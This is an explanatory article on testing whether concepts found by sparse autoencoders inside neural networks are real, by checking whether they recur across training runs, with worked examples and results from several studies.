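# Recurrence across training runs as a test of whether a discovered concept is real

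## What a discovered concept is, and what it means to call one real

Recurrence across training runs is a test for concepts that researchers discover inside neural networks. A neural network learns its task from data, and nobody specifies in advance the categories it will use. To find those categories, researchers run a second, smaller program on the network's internal activity, which returns a list of candidate concepts. This program starts from random numbers, and part of the list changes when researchers run it again with different ones. Whether they should keep the recurring candidates as real and discard the rest as accidents of one run depends on what "real" means and on why the list changes.

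Whether a discovered concept is real matters because many people hope to learn new things by studying what models have learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on scientific data as instruments whose inner workings can suggest hypotheses about the field the data came from. When a concept is new to scientists, there is no known answer to check it against, and recurrence across training runs is one of the few checks that doesn't need one.

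### Activations and directions

A network processes an input in stages, called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that input, called the activation. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Single units, or neurons, often don't correspond to single concepts. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions in the space, where a direction is a fixed mixture of all the numbers in the list. How far an activation reaches along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting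 the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction carried gender.

A layer can have more useful directions than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five made-up properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was rarely present, the network fitted in more of them by using directions that were not all at right angles, which caused some interference. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. If large networks do the same, a layer of 512 neurons could carry thousands of concepts, with only a few present at once. That remains a hypothesis for large language models, and some of what networks represent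 does not fit a single direction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "concept" as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. It need not have a natural description in human language. The field's usual word is "feature", and Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions of it because they were not sure of any one.

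### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers most often search for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a long list. Each direction is called a component, and the full list from one training run is called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. The run they studied most closely had 4,096 components, and their largest had 131,072.

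An SAE consists of two equations. Write x for the activation:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The first is the encoder. It turns the activation into a list of strengths f, one for each component, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that a component can be fully off. The second is the decoder. It multiplies each component's direction (a column of D) by its strength, adds up the results together with a constant c, and so produces the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average:

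loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by λ, which pushes most strengths to zero. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

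Suppose a layer has two neurons and its dictionary has three components, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let c be zero. Suppose also that training has given the encoder the rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with biases 0, 0 and −2. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, then −6 + 4 = −2, then 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. ReLU turns these into strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), exactly the original activation.

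But 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1) also gives (3, 4). With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5 using the diagonal and 0.7 using the other two components, so training favours the diagonal. The lower loss does not make the diagonal true, because the diagonal would also have the lower loss if the layer really held two separate concepts that tended to occur together in those amounts and the diagonal were an abbreviation for the pair.

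An SAE returns components without labels. To label one, researchers collect the inputs on which its strength is highest and describe what those inputs have in common, and a language model now usually writes the description. The component may or may not capture a concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) calls the component a "latent" and the concept a "feature".

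A convincing description of a component is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings, the automatic scores for the descriptions were about as high as for trained models. Separating good components from bad ones therefore requires a test other than readability, such as recurrence across training runs.

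### Two ways to repeat the work

The random seed determines the random numbers that E and D hold before training and, in many setups, the order of the data. Training then changes the numbers in small steps that lower the loss. The loss has many separate low points, so two runs that start from different numbers can settle on different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give this as the mathematical reason for the disagreement they found between runs.

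They trained SAEs on one network with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAEs' starting weights. In one run, a component responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", and the second run contained a nearly identical direction with a nearly identical description. Another component in the first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest available partner in the second run responded to something unrelated, stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. In the largest network they tested, only 30 percent of components had a proper counterpart.

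Both runs used the same activations from one fixed network, so every difference came from the SAE. A more drastic repetition is to retrain the network from new random weights before running the SAE on it. The activations then change too, and there is no reason to expect the axes of one network to match those of the next. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can scramble all the coordinates of word embeddings with a linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but in which each embedding dimension means something else. Directions from two retrained networks therefore cannot be compared directly. Researchers can instead check whether a component from one network is active on the same inputs as a component from the other.

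Rerunning the SAE tests whether a component depends on randomness in the discovery method, while retraining the network tests whether it depends on randomness in the network's own training. A component could appear in every rerun on one network and be missing from every retrained copy. It would then be a stable component specific to that network, useful to someone auditing it but probably useless to someone who wants to learn about the world.

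Published arguments draw on both kinds of repetition. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features, but they take similarities across models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model. Barez and colleagues report decent support for the view that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms. They report weaker support for the stronger view that the networks' internal representations converge, and the measurements behind that view have proved fragile.

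### Three things "real" can mean

In the first sense, a component is real if it is a true factor of the activations. Suppose each activation arose as

x = D₀ z₀ + noise

where D₀ is a fixed list of directions and z₀ a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. A component is then real if it is one of the columns of D₀, whatever its position in the list and whatever its scale. In a synthetic test the researcher builds the data this way and knows D₀, which is the ground truth. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, for instance, drew 16 random directions in a space of 8 dimensions and made each data point from three of them. For a trained language model nobody has D₀, and there may be no such list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of cutting up activation space and should not pass for an inventory of what the model truly uses.

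In the second sense, a component is real if the network uses it in its computation. To test this, researchers subtract the component's contribution from the activation, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the output changes. A component can be real in one sense but not the other. Bricken and colleagues worried that a sufficiently powerful method might recover structure from the activations that the network itself cannot access. This was one of their reasons for choosing the SAE, which is built much like the network's own layers.

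In the third sense, a concept is real if it corresponds to something outside the training data. A component may not, even if it is a true factor and the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of whether language models represent causal information about real things or only the syntax and distribution of words. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the outside domain, because the model may reach its answers by a different process from the one that produced its data. Confirming the hypothesis takes new measurements or experiments.

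Verb tense can be real in one of these senses without being real in another. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using control versions of the task in which a chosen grammatical property, such as tense, could not help with the answer. A simple classifier could still reliably read the property off the network's activations. Tense here is real in the third sense, because it is a fact about the sentence and so the classifier picked up something that tracks the world outside the network. It is not real in the second sense, because it was no use for the task. Whether it is real in the first sense remains open, because a classifier can read a property off a blend of several factors as well as off a single one.

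The same gap appears among SAE components. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked components by how closely each aligned with a classifier that reads truth from the activations, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 200 on the two lists shared 22 components. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 percent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the classifier list flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 percent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in an image model that counts objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although classifiers could recover little about the count from them.

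Agreement between SAE reruns on a fixed network is evidence about the first of these three senses at most, because the SAE's loss depends only on the network's activations, not on what later layers do with them or what the input was about. Showing that a concept is real in the second sense requires interventions, and showing that it is real in the third requires data from outside the model.

### The criterion as two claims

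Song and colleagues say that a component that keeps emerging across runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data than an accident of one run. In practice, people use this criterion both to accept components that recur and to reject those that don't, and these two uses need separate tests.

The first claim is that a component that does not recur is an artifact of the run, meaning that it resulted from that run's random choices and corresponds to nothing in the activations. The second claim is that a component that recurs is real. The risk with the second claim is accepting a spurious component, one that does not correspond to the concept people take it for, however often it recurs.

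The two claims are easy to confuse. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different architectures to converge. This implies that where nothing converges, there was no real pattern, which is claim one. The argument doesn't support claim two, because networks might also converge on something false.

Two imaginary layers show that either claim can hold without the other. The first layer has ten true factors, but the SAE has only six components. Each run finds six true directions, and the seed determines which six. Claim two holds because everything that recurs is real. Claim one fails because a factor found in only one run is as real as the rest.

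In the second layer, the SAE has more capacity than it needs. Each run returns all ten true factors, a few junk directions that differ every time, and the same diagonal direction, which, like the one in the (3, 4) example, stands for two factors that often occur together. Claim one holds because whatever fails to recur is junk, but claim two fails because of the diagonal. More runs would help with the first layer, where every factor would eventually recur, but not with the second, where the diagonal would keep recurring too.

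## How recurrence is measured, and how much of it there is

To tell whether a component recurred in another run, researchers have to match components by their content, because their order is arbitrary. Reordering the columns of a trained SAE's decoder D, the rows of its encoder E and the entries of b in the same way changes how the components are numbered but leaves the reconstructions exactly the same. Two runs that found identical components would therefore still list them in different orders.

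### Matching the components of two runs

The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Most studies compare decoder directions (the columns of D), and some also compare encoder directions (the rows of E).

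There are two common ways to pair components of run A with components of run B, both based on the cosine between every possible pair. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each component in A with the most similar component in B, so several components in A may have the same match. One-to-one matching uses each component at most once and maximizes the total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm can do efficiently.

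Suppose run A has components a₁ and a₂, and run B has b₁ and b₂. The cosine of a₁ is 0.95 with b₁ and 0.20 with b₂. The cosine of a₂ is 0.80 with b₁ and 0.10 with b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, so both seem to have recurred. One-to-one matching picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05, while the reverse gives 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00. So a₂ is paired with b₂, and because their cosine is only 0.10, a₂ counts as missing. The two methods can disagree in this way when run A has split one of run B's components into two close variants.

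The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching matters little on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, matched their components both ways, and the two sets of matched components overlapped by 97.8 percent. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same share of recurring components with either method. They prefer one-to-one matching on principle, while Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest-neighbour matching because it takes much less computation and gives each component its own score.

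After matching, researchers apply a cosine threshold, usually 0.7. This seems loose, because two components with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and only about half of one's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other. Two results give the threshold some support, though. When Paulo and Belrose plotted the cosines of matched pairs, they saw separate high and low humps. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of matched components were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above about 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, with 20 rated pairs in each group. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of recurring components fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

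A different approach ignores directions and compares when two components are active. Researchers run both SAEs on the same inputs, record the strengths f and g of the two components on each input, and compute the correlation:

r = covariance(f, g) / (standard deviation of f × standard deviation of g)

Correlating how strongly two components respond to the same text also works for two retrained networks, whose directions are not comparable. On a single network, it can check matches made by cosine, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. For components that recurred in all their runs, the strengths of the matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90. When they used the second-best match instead, the median was at most 0.03. The closest match by cosine therefore responded to the same text, and the next closest did not.

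### From matches to rates

To give each component a score, Gerasimov and colleagues train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in their random seed and choose one as the anchor. For component i of the anchor, with direction aᵢ, the reappearance rate is

pᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

where bⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is component j of run k, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A component with a match in 76 of 95 other runs has a rate of 0.80.

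The number of runs limits how precisely we can estimate a recurrence rate. With 95 comparisons, the estimate for a component whose true rate is 0.5 will usually be within about 0.05 of that. With two comparisons, the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A component that appears in 80 percent of all possible runs has a 64 percent chance of matching in both, which would give it an estimated rate of 1.

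Song and colleagues propose a score for whole dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries A and A′ with n components each,

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max_σ Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_σ(i))|

where σ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. Despite the name, the score compares directions and makes no use of activation correlations. The absolute value means that a component and its exact opposite count as the same.

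PW-MCC has no threshold, so it can't be read as the share of components that recur. If 80 percent of the components in two runs match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of zero with their partners, PW-MCC is 0.80 and the matched share is 80 percent. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80 instead, PW-MCC is still 0.80 but the matched share is 100 percent. If every pair has a cosine of 0.65, PW-MCC is 0.65 but the matched share is zero.

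### What chance would produce

How high a cosine would two unrelated dictionaries reach? In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that is 0.036. But matching picks the best of many candidates, and the best of n random directions has a cosine of roughly

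√(2 ln n / d)

With n = 16,384 and d = 768, this is √(2 × 9.70 / 768), or about 0.16. The formula gives slightly too high a value for dictionaries of this size, and a more exact calculation gives 0.14. Either way, a match at 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations out, too far to be a coincidence of geometry.

The chance level rises sharply as the dimension shrinks, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of components. Doubling the dictionary to 32,768 components barely changes the chance level of 0.16. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a 128-dimensional network that does arithmetic. The average best match there was 0.73, only 2.44 times the level of random dictionaries, which puts chance at about 0.30. In the synthetic test by Song and colleagues, with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, a random direction typically has a best match of about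 0.68 if sign is ignored, so a threshold of 0.7 would do very little to rule out chance matches.

Average scores are therefore hard to interpret without a null, meaning the score that random dictionaries of the same shape would get. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports short training runs on stored activations in which reconstruction error, the usual measure of training progress, had apparently stopped improving while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5 percent of the null. Longer training raised the similarity. In Liu's arithmetic network, the error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Reconstruction error alone is thus a poor indicator that a dictionary is ready for a recurrence test.

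Random directions may be too easy a null to beat, because learned components crowd together in some regions of the space. Lim and colleagues therefore rotated one whole dictionary at random, which preserves the crowding within it but destroys any correspondence with the other run. After the rotation, no component had a match above 0.7.

As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of components that nearly always recurred was far lower than in the trained GPT-2. Automatic descriptions of the components could still score well on the random network, as Heap and colleagues had found earlier. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the description scores failed to do.

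#### When activations are not centred

The cosine measures angles from the origin, so it can be misleadingly high when all the activations share a large offset. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Language models have such an offset. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations from Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, and took the centre of each group as a direction. The average cosine between these centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation (called centring). In an image model, centring reduced the average cosine from 0.298 to about zero.

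The distortion is worst for methods that keep their components close to actual data points, because those components all share the offset and so look alike in every run. An ordinary SAE is less affected, since the constant c in its decoder can absorb the offset. Still, a comparison of two methods' stability on uncentred activations may be measuring how close their components stay to the mean.

### The measured rates

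Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs, each with 32,768 components, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word, and each one yields one activation. They matched components between runs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a component as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this definition, two runs shared 42 percent of their components. The 30 percent for their largest network came from SAEs with 131,072 components trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

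They then added seven more runs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 percent of a run's components had no match in any of the other eight. If every component had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1 percent (0.58 to the power of 8) would be missing from all eight, so some components must recur almost every time and others hardly ever. The share found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that goes to zero, but nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

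Gerasimov and colleagues measured the spread with 96 runs of a TopK SAE on GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 components, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on 1 billion tokens in the same order. The reappearance rates had a large peak near 100 percent and a smaller one near 0, with an average of about 75 percent. They call a component stable if its rate is at least 95 percent and unstable if it is at most 5 percent. The average is well above the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found. However, the studies differ in the network, the place in the network, the dictionary size and the strictness of the match, so the gap has no single explanation.

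They also compared several types of SAE on the same layer. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each activation. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for switching on each component. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

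| SAE type | Active components | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
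| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Two things stand out to me as needing care when reading these numbers.

In the TopK row with 64 active components, 38 percent of components are neither stable nor unstable. Better reconstruction alone doesn't explain lower recurrence. TopK with 80 active components and JumpReLU with 93 both capture 90.2 percent of the variation, but 11.8 percent of the TopK components are unstable, compared with 3.8 percent for JumpReLU.

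When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the TopK SAE's training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 percent. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

The rates also vary by layer and network. In GPT-2, the unstable share was 21.9 percent at layer 4 and 3.1 percent at layer 10. At layer 18 of Google's Gemma-2 2B, it was 0.5 percent. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 components cut the unstable share at GPT-2's layer 4 from 21.9 to 8.8 percent, but raised it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6.2 to 46.8 percent. Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap with larger dictionaries, but the GPT-2 result shows that this doesn't always hold.

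#### The number of active components

Lim and colleagues varied k, the number of components a TopK SAE may use at once, on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M. They trained three runs for each k, with 8,192 components and 1 billion tokens, and counted a component as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable components was 64 percent at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128, and 3 percent at k = 256.

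Part of the collapse comes from dead components, which never switch on. They made up 69 percent of the dictionary at k = 256, compared with 1.4 percent or less at the smaller values. But only about 16 percent of the components in regular use were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.7 with one calculated for each k from the similarity of random pairs. This raised the share of matches at k = 256 to between 13 and 15 percent, compared with 66 percent or more at the smaller values. Neither correction comes close to eliminating the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend, shown in the TopK rows of the table, and suggest that a tighter limit on active components makes the result depend less on the seed.

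#### The amount of training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with little data, but most components did not match under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition. The BatchTopK SAE shared 2 percent of its components with the reference at 5 million activations, 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. For the ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28 to 47 percent.

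Measured recurrence is much higher under a looser criterion that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree on the partner but sets no minimum cosine. The BatchTopK SAE then already scores 67 percent at 5 million activations. But components can be matched this way without representing the same concept. In one ReLU pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the component from the small run responded to medical topics, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

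These runs may also not have been independent. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the component has the same number in both dictionaries. Numbering is arbitrary, so these matches would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights. If they did, some of the agreement existed before training.

#### A very small dictionary

The highest recurrence rate comes from a dictionary of 15 components. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of steps a language model takes when it reasons. They averaged the activations within each sentence of the model's reasoning and trained a TopK SAE on the averages. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3 percent of components (14 of 15) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

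Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the shape of the activations, not the seed, determines most of their list. That seems right, but the result provides little evidence about whether larger dictionaries can be trusted. An SAE with only 15 components has to use them on the broadest patterns in the data, and there are fewer ways to do that than to divide the same activations into 131,072 pieces.

### Whether TopK or ReLU SAEs recur more

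The studies disagree about whether ReLU or TopK SAEs, the two most familiar types, are more reproducible, but two have results that favor ReLU. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. In the table from Gerasimov and colleagues, the ReLU SAE with 91 active components explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and 76 percent of its components are stable, compared with 62 percent for the TopK SAE.

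Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAE reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, higher than the ReLU SAE's. In their synthetic test, TopK scored 0.97 against 0.63 for recovering the ground truth. The later version of their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), still argues that researchers should report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction.

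Dead components may explain part of the conflict. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose raised this possibility in a public discussion of their paper. A dead component gets little or no training signal, so it can stay near its random starting direction and match nothing in the other run. PW-MCC averages over all components, including dead ones. Suppose a third of a ReLU dictionary is dead and matches at a chance level of 0.15, while the rest matches at 0.9. Its PW-MCC is then 0.65. A TopK dictionary with no dead components and an average match of 0.8 would score higher, even though its working components match less closely on average.

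The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Song and colleagues observed that their ReLU SAE had more components that were almost never active, which lowered its score. In the ReLU dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, at most 0.6 percent of components were unstable, so very few can have been stuck at random starting directions.

Another difference between the comparisons is that Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type that gave the highest PW-MCC, while Paulo and Belrose compared the types at similar sparsity. Brzozowski and Chung leave the question open, and nobody seems to have scored the same runs with and without the dead components yet. The evidence currently favours ReLU on counts of matched components and TopK on average similarity over the whole dictionary.

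### What a reappearance rate describes

Two studies of layer 3 of Pythia-70M show how much the procedure matters. Lim and colleagues found 64 percent of components stable at k = 64. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs, with k from 40 to 320, and found that fewer than 2 percent of components were shared under the strict definition. Even when they compared only decoder directions, as Lim and colleagues did, fewer than 10 percent had a match above 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, but it isn't clear from the two papers which difference in training is responsible.

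Jedryszek and Crook then added a penalty on large weights, and the strictly shared portion of the working components rose to about 35 percent. At k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 components working. The number of shared components rose from at most about 330 to about 600, but much of the increase in the percentage came from having fewer working components.

The network stayed the same in all these comparisons. When Lim and colleagues raised k from 64 to 256, the stable share fell from 64 to 3 percent, even though the activations still contained whatever concepts they had before. A reappearance rate therefore depends on the method, its settings and the matching rule as well as on the concept. Within one set of runs, we can still use it to see which components depend more on the seed. But if one concept has a rate of 90 percent in one study and another has a rate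 of 40 percent in a different study, we cannot conclude from those rates which concept is more likely to be real.

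## The case that components which do not recur are artifacts

In the 96 runs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, some components came back almost every time and others almost never. Many researchers have suspected that the ones that don't come back are artifacts of the run. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A factor that is present in the activations lowers the loss of any run that finds it, so training should pull every run towards it.
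2. A run's starting weights are random numbers and contain no information about the activations.
3. If a component appears in one run and no other, only the starting weights set that run apart, so the component must come from them.

The second step is true by construction. The first is weaker, because a run can be pulled towards a factor and still miss it. Suppose each run finds a given true factor with probability q, and a junk direction never recurs. Failing to find a component in n other runs then multiplies the odds that it is real by (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.9, two failures cut the odds to 1 percent of their original value. If q is 0.1, eight failures cut them only to 43 percent. The argument therefore gets weaker as q falls, and nobody knows q for a real network.

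The third step also has a gap. The starting weights may determine only which real factors a run finds, as in the imaginary layer with ten factors and room for six.

### Where the argument came from

The AI safety company Conjecture made an early version of this argument in December 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers made synthetic data with twice as many factors as dimensions and found that an SAE could recover the factors' true directions if the sparsity penalty was in the right range. The true factors of a real network are unknown, so they needed another way to choose the penalty and the dictionary size. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but has "only one way to be right", so two dictionaries of different sizes should agree most when both have found the true factors.

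Agreement peaked near the right settings on the synthetic data but stayed low on a small language model. The researchers listed possible reasons, including dictionaries that were too small, incomplete training, noise in the activations, and features that occupy a range of directions instead of a single one. One of the researchers later wrote that the language model dictionaries had probably not trained for long enough.

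At this stage, agreement was used to choose settings for a whole dictionary. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers* applied it to single components. The post describes SAEs of several sizes trained on a 128-dimensional layer of a tiny language model. For each component in a smaller dictionary, the researchers found the highest cosine similarity with any component in a larger one. The values fell into two groups, one with a peak near 1 and the other with a peak between about 0.25 and 0.4. Most components of the 512-component dictionary were in the upper group. The 2,048-component dictionary had more components in the upper group, but most of its components were in the lower one.

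Robert Huben, who commented on the work, simulated random vectors and found a peak in the same place as the lower peak. This agrees with the chance formula in the previous section, which gives 0.36 for 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions. Many of the unmatched components were never active. Researchers in this community guessed that the upper group contained the real features and the lower group contained dead components or noise, though they acknowledged that the larger dictionary might have missed some meaningful features.

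The comparison with random vectors doesn't distinguish noise from missed factors. A chance-level match means the other dictionary contains nothing similar to the component. We'd expect that if the component were junk, but also if it were a true factor that the other run missed.

Researchers soon also treated recurrence as evidence that a component is real. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE in which more than half of the components were active less than once in 10,000 inputs. Nearly all of these rare components had almost the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared with other seeds, which the author took as a sign that it was a fact about the model and not an artifact, though the author could not say what it meant. But when the author trained an SAE that had to stay at right angles to this direction, another cluster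 of rare components formed around a new one. Something in the training procedure was therefore probably producing the clusters.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports the opposite result from a similar test. Dense components are active on a large share of inputs, and it was unclear whether SAE training created them. The researchers removed the directions that these components span from the activations, trained a new SAE on the rest, and found that virtually no dense components formed. This is more direct evidence about artifacts than a count of matches, because a method that produced dense components from any data should have produced them again.

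### Removing unstable components

The best current evidence for the artifact argument comes from an experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues deleted components from an SAE's reconstruction and measured the damage. Unstable components were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. The researchers more than offset this difference by deleting four unstable components for every stable one (4 × 0.18 = 0.72), choosing them at random and repeating each draw ten times.

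Deleting unstable components from the reconstruction made little difference to how much variance it explained, or to how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the damaged reconstruction replaced the original activation. Deleting a quarter as many stable components did far more harm on both measures.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the components of many runs and dropped near-duplicates. From this pool they built new dictionaries of 16,384 components and trained each one briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The dictionary made from the most frequently recurring components explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The one made from the least frequently recurring components did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and trained for the same time.

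A dictionary that starts out worse than random numbers could still consist of components that each correspond to something real. Unstable components are concentrated in a smaller part of the space than stable ones, so a dictionary built only from them may reconstruct badly because it describes that part many times over and neglects the rest.

One result from the same experiment counts against the artifact argument. The dictionary of frequently recurring components started with none whose reappearance rate was near zero, but during the brief training some moved towards directions that recur less often. These directions can't be left over from random starting weights, since the dictionary didn't start from random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that at least some unstable directions help with reconstruction and are not merely random artifacts.

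A small effect on the average loss also doesn't show that a component is unreal. If a component is active on one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 1, deleting it raises the average loss by only 0.0001. The four-to-one ratio corrects for frequency across the group, but not for strength. More of the stable components reach very high strengths, and deleting a strong component leaves a larger error. The deletion experiment does establish that most of the reconstruction doesn't depend on unstable components.

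### What unstable components respond to

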